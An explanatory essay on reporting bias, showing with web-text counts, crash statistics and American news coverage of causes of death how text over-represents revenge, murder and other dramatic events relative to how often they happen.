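# Reporting bias: why text does not show how common spite, revenge and cruelty are

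## Why writers leave out the ordinary

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens or is true. People rarely write about ordinary events, such as a neighbour hearing an insult over the fence and letting it pass. If the neighbour had thrown a brick through a window in response, a police officer and an insurer would have written it up, perhaps a local reporter too, and people on the street would have messaged each other about it. Someone who knew the street only from those documents would know about the brick but not how many insults people had let pass.

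Text frequency is how often a body of text mentions a kind of event. Event frequency is how often that kind of event happens, and it must be stated per person, per occasion or per year.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) named this mismatch. It was written for engineers who built programs to collect general knowledge from text, most of whom assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. That assumption has some basis. One such program, Knext, extracted from books, news, Wikipedia and blogs the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse claim only 126 times. But from the same texts it extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Another system, Cyc, once inferred that everyone born before 1900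 was famous, because its records included only famous people from that period.

### Saying enough, and being worth hearing

Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to two pressures on anyone who communicates: to tell people what they do not already know and to tell them what they care about.

The first pressure follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as cooperative. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he says each speaker tries to contribute what the exchange needs at that point. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. He gives the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

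Grice had doubts about the second half. He thought that too much information might only waste time, and that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule it out. He answered the first doubt by saying that surplus information can also mislead, because hearers suppose that the speaker had some point in providing it. In his best-known example, somebody asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark is true of nearly every bank clerk, but it makes the friend sound dishonest. The same goes for peaceable behaviour. If a writer says that Maria did not take revenge on her brother, readers will assume that he had wronged her and that she might have taken revenge. A writer who doesn't want to suggest this has to leave the sentence out.

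Philosophers still argue over Grice's maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes critics who find them too undeveloped to explain many cases, and others, including Wilson and Sperber, who derive them from more general principles. This dispute matters little here, because a writer guided by relevance alone would also leave out what the reader takes for granted.

A stronger objection is that Grice was describing conversation, and most text is not conversation. Image captions offer a way to test whether his account also applies to writing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" rather than saying how many people are standing behind the field. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, actually describe where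 things are relative to one another. When they compared different instructions for annotating the same photographs, some produced two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions as others. This is what one would expect if people see these facts but omit them because nobody has asked. Adding more captions of the usual sort therefore doesn't supply the missing facts, and Kamath and colleagues found that larger training sets did not by default give image-and-text models the missing skills.

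New information is not always worth reporting, though. The number of tiles on a roof would be news to almost everyone but would interest almost nobody. The linguist William Labov, who spent decades recording people's accounts of their own lives, studied what makes an event worth telling. A story takes up much more of a conversation than an ordinary remark, so the teller has to justify the time. Labov (2014), in *Ordinary events*, holds that a narrator builds the story around its "most reportable event", the one that is least common and has the largest consequences for the people involved.

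One of the stories Labov returned to most often came from Harold Shambaugh, whom an interviewer recorded in Ohio in 1970. Shambaugh had been drinking with his shipmates in South America when a Norwegian sailor accused him of sitting with the sailor's woman. Shambaugh shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing he knew, he was lying on the floor with his throat cut. Sailors must have quarrelled and then gone back to their drinks on a great many other evenings, but those evenings did not each produce a twelve-line story like Shambaugh's.

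Stories do include ordinary events, but the selection is skewed. The rarer an event, the harder it is to believe, so the teller has to explain how it came about, tracing its causes back to something that needs no explanation. Labov's example is a Scottish woman's account of her father's death. Her mother sits him outside on a fine afternoon, takes the bus to the shops, hurries back, hangs up her coat and makes coffee, then shakes him and finds that he is dead. The account includes the coat and the coffee because he died that afternoon, and it leaves out the mother's other afternoons. Counting the everyday acts in stories therefore gives a sample of everyday acts that led up to something unusual.

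Newspapers routinely cater to this taste. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, read 711 lead stories from the news pages of ten British papers in November 2014 and coded what made each one news. They classed 442 as bad news, 345 as surprising and 137 as good news (a story could fall into several classes). They also proposed making conflict a separate news value, which their older list had included under bad news. The 25 stories that British audiences shared most on Facebook and Twitter that year leaned more towards entertainment, but 14 were still bad news and only 5 were good news. Nobody coded the events that the papers left out, so these figures cannot show how much of the bad news reflects editors' taste and how much reflects a bad month. Separating the two would require an independent count of events.

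### Five hypotheses

Gordon and Van Durme broke the two pressures down into five more specific hypotheses:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, and not a yellow pencil or a man with two. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it."
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is no surprise. Reports of a forest fire give the number of people who died and homes that burned, and leave out the chipmunks. Someone describing a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, common as it is.
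3. Even unusual facts go unmentioned when they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it seldom matters enough to report.
4. The bias differs by genre. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes, and a celebrity weekly and a financial daily each over-report something else. Labov notes a similar thing about speech: almost any event will do as a story at a family dinner, and very few will do before a committee of Congress.
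5. Some knowledge hardly ever gets stated at all, because people have it before they can talk or pick it up by handling things. One solid object cannot be in two places. People do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding pain.

Gordon and Van Durme offered these as hypotheses, with examples, and said that a full model would need real-world frequencies, which nobody has for most kinds of event. In their counts of web text, murder appears far more often than hugging, which shows that the distortion exists but not how large it is in general.

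The first two hypotheses can make opposite predictions, since an event may be both expected and important. They agree that writers will tend to leave out an insult that someone lets pass, because letting it pass is expected and changes nothing, and that they will tend to report a killing in a feud. For many cases in between, such as a colleague quietly withholding a favour after a slight, the hypotheses give no firm prediction.

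### An accounting of mentions

It helps to write the bias down as arithmetic. For any kind of event k,

Mentions of kind k = N × w + U

N is the number of events of that kind in a stated population and period. The reporting weight, w, is the average number of mentions per event, including events that nobody mentions. It equals the chance that anyone writes about an event times the average number of mentions an event gets if someone does. U is the number of mentions that refer to no real event.

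The two parts of w can vary enormously between kinds of event. Shambaugh's wound shows how large the second part can get. Labov retold and analysed the story over about twenty years, published it, and invited his readers to memorise it and tell it to others, so this one cut throat has been mentioned a great many times.

Mentions of things that did not happen are easy to forget, and for violent subjects there may be many of them. They come from fiction, metaphors, threats and denials. Saying that a bank clerk hasn't been to prison yet, for example, adds a mention of prison but no prisoner. Labov found that people telling true stories regularly bring in what did not happen, or might have, to show how much was at stake in what did. Gordon and Van Durme give cases in which a program takes such material literally. From the idiom "when pigs fly" it concludes that pigs may fly, and from repeated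 mentions of the film *True Lies* it concludes that lies may be true. People also copy song lyrics all over the web, which multiplies mentions of whatever the songs are about.

In a made-up example, the residents of a town of 100,000 let a million insults pass in one year and respond to another twenty with violent attacks.

| | Insults let pass | Revenge attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the year (N) | 1,000,000 | 20 |
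| Chance that anyone writes about one | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Mentions for each event that gets any | 1 | 30 |
| Reporting weight (w) | 0.00001 | 15 |
| Mentions of real events (N × w) | 10 | 300 |
| Mentions of no real event (U) | 40 | 700 |
| All mentions | 50 | 1,000 |

The town's text mentions revenge attacks twenty times as often as insults let pass, although insults let pass are 50,000 times as common. None of the inputs is far-fetched. The text also follows changes in the town only loosely. If the attacks fell by half, to ten, mentions of them would fall only from 1,000 to 850, because there would be as many films and threats as before.

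The same town also shows why the unit matters. Its people commit twenty revenge attacks per 100,000 inhabitants per year, and they answer about two in every 100,000 insults with an attack. Both figures are event frequencies, but the first describes how dangerous the town is and the second describes how its people respond to a wrong. A town where people insulted each other less could have fewer attacks per inhabitant but more per insult.

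### Revenge, spite and cruelty

The formula works only for clearly defined kinds of event, and everyday speech blurs revenge, spite and cruelty. Revenge is harming someone in return for a wrong that the avenger believes they did. The belief may be mistaken, as the Norwegian sailor's may have been. Spite is harming someone while also making oneself worse off, with no material gain. It need not follow a wrong. For example, a man might take an unpaid day off work to spoil a stranger's garden party. Cruelty is causing suffering deliberately or with indifference to it, whether or not the doer loses anything. A guard who leaves a prisoner in an unheated cell because he can't be bothered to fetch a blanket is cruel, though he is not taking revenge and loses nothing himself. One act can be all three, as when a husband burns the furniture he and his wife own together so that she will be miserable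 without it after leaving him.

There are reasons to expect writers to over-report serious revenge, such as a stabbing. It matters because it harms somebody, and it comes with an explanation. Labov's narrator has to say how an extraordinary event came about, and an earlier wrong provides a good reason. But most revenge is probably minor, such as not returning a call. The third hypothesis covers these acts, which are too trivial to write down and often go unnoticed by everyone except the person who did them. A single reporting weight for "revenge" averages over both kinds, even though the revenge that appears in text is mostly serious.

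Spite is hard for writers to identify. To report an act as spite, a writer must know that it hurt the doer and gained them nothing, and spiteful people can usually offer a more respectable motive. When writers do recognize spite, it ought to interest them, because people expect others to look after their own interests and are surprised when they don't. Searching a body of text for the word "spite" will overcount it, since most of the matches will be "in spite of".

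Whether cruelty gets recorded depends largely on who suffers and who is able to write. A shocking case can fill newspapers for weeks, while cruelty in private may produce no document at all. Where cruelty is customary, the people around it may not think it worth recording. As the example of the chipmunks in the forest fire illustrates, writers also leave out suffering, however much of it there is, when they and their readers place little value on the victims. Text may therefore either overstate or understate how common cruelty is overall.

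### People and models

Text is only one source of evidence on how often, per person or per wrong suffered, people take revenge, act from spite or treat others cruelly. Other sources include surveys, diaries and official records.

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from the frequencies in its training corpus, the collection of text that its makers train it on. The corpus contains mentions of events, but nothing in it marks how much more likely some events are to be mentioned than others. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) names this as one of the obstacles to learning about events from text alone. A model may still be able to overcome it. Gordon and Van Durme observe that people reveal what is normal while talking about something else. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people sleep daily, and "both my legs hurt" implies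 that they have two legs. A corpus also contains crime statistics and psychology papers, so a model might in principle learn that revenge attacks are rare from the same text that mentions them constantly. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers and acts, may change its conduct without changing what it would estimate about people.

The two questions can therefore have different answers. A good survey could establish how often the Dutch retaliate without showing what a model predicts they will do, and a model that predicts revenge everywhere would not be evidence that people are vengeful.

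## Murders, hugs and plane crashes in a trillion words of web text

Researchers in language processing usually trace the idea of reporting bias to a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme, which added counts to an older observation. Havasi, Speer and Alonso had remarked in 2007 that common sense is hard to extract from text because people tend not to state the obvious.

Most of the counts come from a list that Google compiled around 2006 from about a trillion words of web text. It gives sequences of up to five words and the number of times each appears. Anyone can look up "hugged" or "won the race", but the list doesn't show which pages the words came from.

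The other counts come from Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. *Open Knowledge Extraction through Compositional Language Processing* (Van Durme and Schubert, 2008) describes how Knext parses each sentence and applies 80 rules that turn its phrases into logical statements. It drops adjectives and other details and replaces names with types, so a passage about Spaniards who wanted to be rid of Franco becomes "Persons may want to be rid of a dictator". It then discards empty or malformed statements and puts the rest into rough English. One sentence in the paper's sample suggested that cock fights are still legal in six American states because people there still eat chicken, but no longer dogs. From this Knext produced "Cock fights can be legal" and "Persons may eat chicken". By 2013 it had collected 73 million different claims and recorded how often each came up.

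| | Times Knext extracted "a person may…" | Times in the web text |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke | 372,042 | 11,577,917 |
| Laughed | 179,395 | 3,904,519 |
| Murdered | 16,890 | 2,843,529 |
| Inhaled | 5,617 | 984,613 |
| Breathed | 41,215 | 725,034 |
| Hugged | 11,453 | 610,040 |
| Blinked | 21,973 | 390,692 |
| Was late | 31,168 | 368,922 |
| Exhaled | 4,052 | 168,985 |
| Was on time | 14 | 23,997 |

In the web text, "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed" and almost five times as often as "hugged". "Was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time".

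The comparison between murder and breathing has since become a stock example. Kamath and colleagues write that "people murder" is a more likely word pair than "people breathe". But the 2013 counts are for "murdered" and "breathed" on their own, and even their ranking depends on the counting method. The order is reversed in the Knext column. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this at least partly to filtering, since Knext discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim.

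Verb counts are also an imperfect measure of events. "Murdered" turns up when a singer has murdered a song or a team got murdered in the second half. Breathing mostly turns up as "breath" or "breathing", which this count misses. The table also does not support a simple rule that the dramatic crowds out the ordinary. Speaking and laughing are both ahead of murder, presumably because reporters and novelists need those verbs to present what people said.

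Inhaling and exhaling make a better comparison, because everyone does one as often as the other. "Inhaled" is still almost six times as common as "exhaled". Some of this may be real reporting bias, since people mention it when someone inhales smoke or poison. But some of it must come from phrases like "inhaled steroids", where "inhaled" is an adjective, and we can't tell from the list of word sequences how much comes from each.

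Body parts avoid most of these difficulties. Nearly everyone has the same ones, so differences in how often they are mentioned don't reflect how many people have them. Gordon and Van Durme counted each part after "his", "her", "my" or "your". Eyes appeared 18,455,030 times and spleens 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1, or 195 to 1 if each eye counts separately. Gallbladders appeared only 17,419 times.

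Races are similar, because most have at least as many losers as winners. "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. People may avoid the word "lost" out of tact, so Gordon and Van Durme also counted neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", which together appear only 22,512 times.

### Mentions per crash

For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme compared official American counts for 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appear in the web text. The last column here gives the number of mentions per crash.

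| | Miles travelled per crash | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Per mile, motorcycles crashed about three times as often as cars, and cars about 200 times as often as planes. Yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. If these figures are taken at face value, a plane crash produced about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

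The figure of 7,300 mentions per plane crash is unreliable because it is based on only 83 crashes, a count that leaves out most small-aircraft accidents. A writer who mentions a plane crash may well mean a private plane. AVweb's *It's Official*, a news report on the 2006 safety figures, gives 31 accidents for major airlines, 54 for on-demand operators such as charter firms, and 1,515 for general aviation, which is largely private flying. Dividing by all 1,600 accidents gives about 380 mentions each.

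The car figure may be off in the other direction. A later government table, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Passenger Car Occupant Safety Data* (2012), counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. If the 2006 figure also counts vehicles, there could be as many as 0.8 mentions per crash.

The mentions are also not limited to 2006 or to the United States. People write about plane crashes for decades but soon stop writing about most minor car crashes. If the plane mentions covered fifty years of accidents and the car mentions only one, each plane crash would have about 7.5 mentions, roughly nine times the higher car figure. Including foreign crashes would narrow the gap further. Plane crashes probably still get more mentions per crash, but the factor of 18,000 comes mostly from mismatched counts.

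Mentions per crash also only approximates the reporting weight, because some mentions, such as those about films, fear of flying or insurance policies, don't refer to a real crash. These mentions distort the figures for rare events most. If there were 83,000 of them for plane crashes, they would account for 1,000 of the 7,300 mentions per crash. The same number would add only 0.02 to the figure for car crashes. Murderous revenge is rare and popular in fiction, so fictional mentions would inflate any figure for it in the same way.

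### What repetition is good for

Engineers had a serious argument for treating repetition as a sign of truth. Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005) worked it out in a model called Urns, in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*. A program might search the web for phrases like "cities such as Paris" and collect the names, some of which will be mistakes. The model treats each name collected as a ball drawn from an urn, where a real city's name is on many balls and any particular mistake is on few.

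Suppose, as a made-up example, that the urn holds 100 real cities, each written on ten balls, and 100 mistakes, each written on one ball. The program draws a ball 220 times, putting it back each time. A name that comes up exactly once has a 62% chance of being a real city. For a name that comes up three times, the chance is more than 99%, because the program rarely draws the same mistake three times.

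The full model also allows for the size of the sample and for agreement between different search phrases. Downey and colleagues found that when the program had no hand-labelled examples to learn from, its log likelihoods, which measure how well its probabilities fit, were 15 times better on average than those of earlier methods. The model can also give a higher probability to a claim with fewer hits. "Countries such as Washington" had 31 hits on the web and "throwable objects such as bean bags" had three, but Urns should give the bean bags the higher probability, because the web has far more lists of countries in which mistakes can appear.

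So repetition can be good evidence that a claim is true, but that doesn't make it evidence of how often something happens. Once a program has established that people sometimes murder each other, another million reports don't make this any truer, and nothing in the model converts them into a rate. Gordon and Van Durme point out that Urns is meant for particular facts, such as the year of Einstein's birth. It also needs many examples of each relation, whereas a lot of common sense appears only a handful of times even on the web.

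Even for judging plausibility, more repetition can soon stop helping. Van Durme and Schubert rated 480 of Knext's claims, 60 from each of eight frequency bands, ranging from claims extracted once to claims extracted thousands of times. Claims extracted at least twice were rated higher than those extracted once, but ratings stayed about the same with further repetition.

Counting more text would not correct the estimates of how common murders and hugs are. If Google had counted ten trillion words of the same sort, mentions of both would have increased about tenfold, and their ratio would hardly have changed. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the difference between the reporting weights, which comes from what writers choose to mention.

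*Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) notes that an observed count alone does not determine both the true number of events and the probability that someone reports one. A hundred reports could come from a hundred events that people always report, or from ten thousand events that they report only 1% of the time.

A different kind of text might help, but only if it includes what people usually leave out. When Kamath and colleagues added captions translated from other languages to the training data of an image-and-text model, its accuracy at counting objects fell from 43% to 23%, and its accuracy on negation rose only from 12% to 16%, still below chance. Asking people for longer captions didn't solve the problem either, because they added more of the kinds of detail they already tended to mention and no more of the kinds they had been leaving out.

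### What writers give away

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking instead at what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people use money to buy things, a fact hardly anyone would write down for its own sake. This approach is still biased. They note that text has many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

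Sentences about disappointed expectations are a richer source. A writer who says "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" evidently thinks that dropped glasses tend to break. *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that collects such sentences. The program searches parsed text for eight patterns built around phrases such as "but did not" and "hoping to", removes incidental detail, and rewrites each match as a rule. If the pattern signals a disappointed expectation, the program reverses the second half. For example, it turns a sentence about a ship that raised its anchor and ran out its guns "but did not fire a shot" into the rule that a ship that raises its anchor and runs out its guns may fire a shot.

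"But" can also contrast something good with something bad, as in "he is very clever but eccentric". Reversing that sentence would give the odd rule that clever men may not be eccentric. The program therefore looks up the two adjectives in a list of positive and negative words, and if one is positive and the other negative, it leaves the sentence unchanged.

Two judges rated 100 of the resulting rules, taken from personal stories on blogs, from 1 (a reasonable general claim) to 5 (not a reasonable general claim). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45. One good rule was that someone who texts a man may get a reply. One bad rule was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, which described only one girl on one occasion.

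These rules say what may happen, not how often. For that, Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, turned to sentences about time. People may write that Bob hasn't slept in two days, but nobody writes that he hasn't slept in two hours. Their method has four steps:

1. Take Knext's most frequent claims and keep those about events, such as eating lunch, rather than states, such as having a head.
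2. Keep only events that people do regularly, judging by phrases like "every week" or "like clockwork".
3. Search books, news, blogs and Wikipedia for three kinds of evidence. Stated frequencies ("daily") give the rate directly. Disappointed expectations ("hasn't slept in two days") show that people expect the event at least that often. Mentions of the last or next occasion ("went to the dentist last month") suggest that it happens at most that often, since someone who showers every day wouldn't write "I took a shower last year".
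4. For each kind of evidence, pick the best-supported interval, from hourly to yearly. Keep the two intervals with the most support. If they are far apart, choose the more frequent one, and otherwise the less frequent.

The last rule deals with exaggeration. If some people say they haven't slept for days and others say they haven't slept for years, the program uses days.

Two judges rated 200 of these frequencies on a similar scale, and their averages were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Labelling every event "daily" got worse averages of 3.06 and 3.51. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the "daily" labels also went to events that the program would have screened out as irregular. Gordon and Schubert defend this by saying that the screening is part of what they were testing. The screening was rough, and the judges thought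 that about 30 of 100 events it had rejected could reasonably count as regular.

The frequencies also describe only people who already do the activity, so knowing that regular taxi drivers tend to drive daily or several times a week doesn't help estimate how many people drive taxis.

Zhou, Ning and colleagues later used similar patterns to train a language model in *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (2020). People rarely write that opening a door took three seconds, though they may well write that it took an hour. But "I opened my door during the fire alarm" puts an upper limit on how long opening it took. Zhou and colleagues extracted 25 million such expressions from news text and further trained BERT, an early language model, on a selection of them. On a scale of nine units from seconds to centuries, its estimates of how often events happen were off by 1.17 units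 on average, compared with 1.68 for BERT without the extra training. An error of 1.17 units is still more than the difference between daily and weekly. On a separate set of questions about frequency, the model's score rose from 43.3% to 45.1%.

All three studies tested their answers against what people found plausible, not against a count of events. This hardly matters for sleep and lunch, because everyone knows roughly how often people sleep and eat.

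### "He didn't even retaliate"

None of these papers reports results for revenge, but the 2011 program could turn a sentence like "He insulted her, but she did not retaliate" into something like "If a male insults a female, then she may retaliate". If many writers wrote sentences like the first, that would be some evidence that they expect insults to lead to retaliation.

A count of how often web text mentions revenge would be weak evidence of how often retaliation happens. Gordon and Schubert's 2012 method would not apply, because revenge isn't a regular event. They exclude "overcome adversity" because it depends on some scenario arising, and their program also classed filing lawsuits as irregular. Revenge likewise depends on somebody first doing wrong, and people don't say "she hasn't taken revenge in days."

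The larger difficulty is that people's expectations about spite and revenge may come from news and fiction. People know about sleep from their own lives, but they see much less of what strangers do after being cheated or humiliated. If they rely on news and fiction instead, the patterns would bring back the bias they were meant to avoid.

The word "even" is also a problem because writers are most likely to use it after a serious provocation. The sentences would therefore over-represent assaults and betrayals and leave out minor offences such as queue-jumping. "Even" can also express what someone should have done, rather than what people usually do. A writer may complain that a man "didn't even apologise" while knowing that most people in his position don't. "He didn't even retaliate" could express contempt for cowardice or admiration for restraint.

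The program's treatment of "but" would add to the confusion. Read as a disappointed expectation, "she was angry but forgiving" implies that angry people tend not to forgive. But if the word list marks "angry" as bad and "forgiving" as good, the program misses that implication and produces the claim that an angry woman may be forgiving.

Researchers could also collect sentences that point the other way, such as "he actually slashed her tyres over a parking space", which implies that most people would have let it go. But to compare the number of surprised reports of revenge and of restraint, they would need to know how likely writers are to record each. Revenge makes a better story, so writers are probably more likely to record it.

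Comparing wrongs with one another looks more promising. If writers add "but didn't retaliate" to a larger share of the punches they mention than of the snubs, they probably expect retaliation more after a punch. Such comparisons could rank wrongs by how much writers expect retaliation, but finding out what share of punches or snubs people actually avenge would still require asking or watching them.

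## Causes of death in American news

Deaths are the best case for measuring reporting bias because a true count exists. Every American death certificate is assigned one underlying cause, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the totals. Unlike the crash comparison, a study of deaths can also use articles from the same year as the deaths.

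*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their news coverage. Its publisher, Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, took twelve leading causes of death and added drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism because the media cover them so heavily. These fifteen causes accounted for about three quarters of American deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths from these causes but received 7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website, while homicide and terrorism received more than half.

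Our World in Data also published exact shares for each outlet and for a collection of more than 200 American news sources. The table gives these shares as percentages for nine of the fifteen causes.

| | Deaths | *New York Times* | *Washington Post* | Fox News | 200+ sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Cancer | 26.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
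| Stroke | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| COVID-19 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Suicide | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Homicide | 1.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 44.1 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and the published ratio for it is over 18,000. That calculation rounds terrorism's share of deaths up to 0.001%. Without the rounding, the ratio would be about 26,000.

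### What counted as an article about homicide

Acisu (2025), in a methodology document of the same title, explains how the team counted articles using Media Cloud, an open database of online news. To exclude passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary, the team required an article to contain at least one keyword for the cause and two related words within 1,000 words of each other. The search for strokes also excluded any article that mentioned golf.

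The keywords for homicide include "assault", "shooting", "stabbing" and "domestic violence". An article about a shooting that wounded two people therefore counts as homicide coverage, and so does one about a murder in Paris. The terrorism keywords include "hostage" and "car bomb". Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, so many of the terrorism articles were probably about deaths other than the 16 in the United States.

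Acisu accepts such articles because they still make readers aware of a cause of death. That is reasonable for a study of what readers see, but a problem for estimating a reporting weight, because the articles and the deaths have to be about the same kind of event. The search for heart disease is also broad and picks up articles about high blood pressure, so the errors partly offset each other, though the study doesn't show by how much.

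An older and much smaller study, *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (Bomlitz and Brezis, 2008), took more care to exclude irrelevant reports. It counted American newspaper, television and radio reports on six health hazards in 2003, checked at least 400 reports from each search, and scaled the totals by the proportion that were relevant. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people but generated over 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed almost 800,000.

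Among the six hazards, those that caused more deaths tended to get less coverage (a correlation of −0.93). But Bomlitz and Brezis acknowledge that their choice of hazards may have biased this result, and a short list that mixes alarming new threats with familiar ones is likely to produce a strong negative correlation. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) ranked a different list, including tobacco, diet, firearms and motor vehicles, by deaths and by coverage, and found almost no correlation (−0.02).

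### From shares to weights

The figure of 43 for homicide is not a reporting weight. Dividing a cause's share of articles by its share of deaths gives

w ÷ average w for all the causes on the list

where w is the number of articles per death. The result therefore depends on what else is on the list. If Our World in Data had left out terrorism, the *New York Times* would still have published the same number of articles per homicide, but the 43 would have become 53.

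The *New York Times* published about 450 times as many articles per homicide as per death from heart disease. It published 6,469 articles for about 22,400 homicides, or one for every 3.5 deaths, and 436 articles for 680,981 deaths from heart disease, or one for every 1,562. Comparing shares gives the same ratio. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, heart disease's was about 0.096 times its share, and 43 divided by 0.096 is about 450.

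This relative weight is what an inference from text needs. Someone who has only the articles knows how many there are about each subject, and wants to know how many events there were:

homicides ÷ heart deaths = (homicide articles ÷ heart disease articles) ÷ relative weight

The *New York Times* published about 15 homicide articles for each article about heart disease. Taken at face value, this ratio would mean that homicide kills 15 times as many people. Dividing the 15 by 451, the unrounded relative weight, gives one homicide for every 30 heart deaths, which is correct, but only because the 451 came from the same data. Dividing by 43 would give one homicide for every three heart deaths, which is ten times too many.

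The weight is also an average across killings that get very different amounts of coverage. Even if each of the 6,469 articles had covered a different American homicide, more than two thirds of the victims would have had no article.

### Using one outlet's weight for another

A correction is useful only if it works on text other than the text it came from. The relative weight of homicide against heart disease is 451 in the *New York Times*, 489 in the *Washington Post*, 693 on the Fox News website and 384 in the larger collection. Applied to the *New York Times* articles, the *Washington Post*'s weight would give one homicide for every 33 heart disease deaths, the collection's one for every 26, and Fox's one for every 47. The true figure is one for every 30. Fox's weight is therefore off by about half, whereas using no weight produces an error of a factor of 450.

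The relative weight falls only to 382 when articles that mention a keyword just once are also counted. This change more than doubles the number of *New York Times* articles about heart disease and roughly doubles the number about homicide.

So a correction factor for American news looks measurable, but the agreement between outlets is weaker evidence than it seems because all four weights come from the same keywords. If half the homicide articles in every outlet were about foreign or non-fatal violence, all four weights would be twice as high as they should be but would agree just as closely.

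### Using one year's weight for another

If the weight stayed constant and fiction and other stray mentions had no effect, coverage of a cause would rise and fall exactly with deaths from it. Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how closely coverage and deaths move together. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that Isch's 2025 paper covers 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020, with monthly figures for 14 risks.

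Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage, according to Isch's summary, *Death in the news*. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths from it, while coverage of cancer moved independently of cancer deaths.

This shows that newspapers are a poor guide to whether a cause of death is becoming more common. The weight may still be useful, because deaths from a common disease may not change much from month to month. In a made-up example, deaths vary by 2% from month to month and the number of articles per death varies independently by 14%. Deaths would then explain about 2% of the variation in coverage, as in Isch's data. But the monthly swings would largely cancel out over a year, so a weight measured over that year would typically be off by only about 4%.

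Comparing years further apart is a better test of whether coverage has changed. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published counts of the deaths that a local American newspaper had reported in a year. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) quotes their finding that the newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less common. Adjusted for how common each was, the newspaper gave homicide about 12 times the weight of suicide. In the 2023 data the figure is between 25 and 30, depending on the outlet. It may have doubled in 45 years, or the difference may arise because one study counted reported deaths and the other counted articles.

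Isch's figures suggest a larger discrepancy. He found one article for every 323 heart deaths and one for every three homicides, so each homicide got about 100 times as much coverage as each heart death, not 450 times. His keywords, outlets and years were all different, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to change over time. Measurement alone can create an apparent trend. Pilar and colleagues searched two news databases and found changes in coverage that did not fully match. Acisu, however, repeated the analysis for 2021 with worldwide deaths and found that homicide and terrorism were still heavily over-represented, even during the pandemic.

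The number of articles per death varies most for terrorism. Isch found 36 articles per death, about 12,000 times the figure for heart disease. The *New York Times* in 2023 had about 176 per death, about 275,000 times its figure for heart disease. Much of this difference probably comes from the attacks of September 2001, which fall within Isch's period. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and received enormous coverage, but not hundreds of times as much as an attack that kills ten. When events differ this much in size, articles per attack may be a more useful measure than articles per death.

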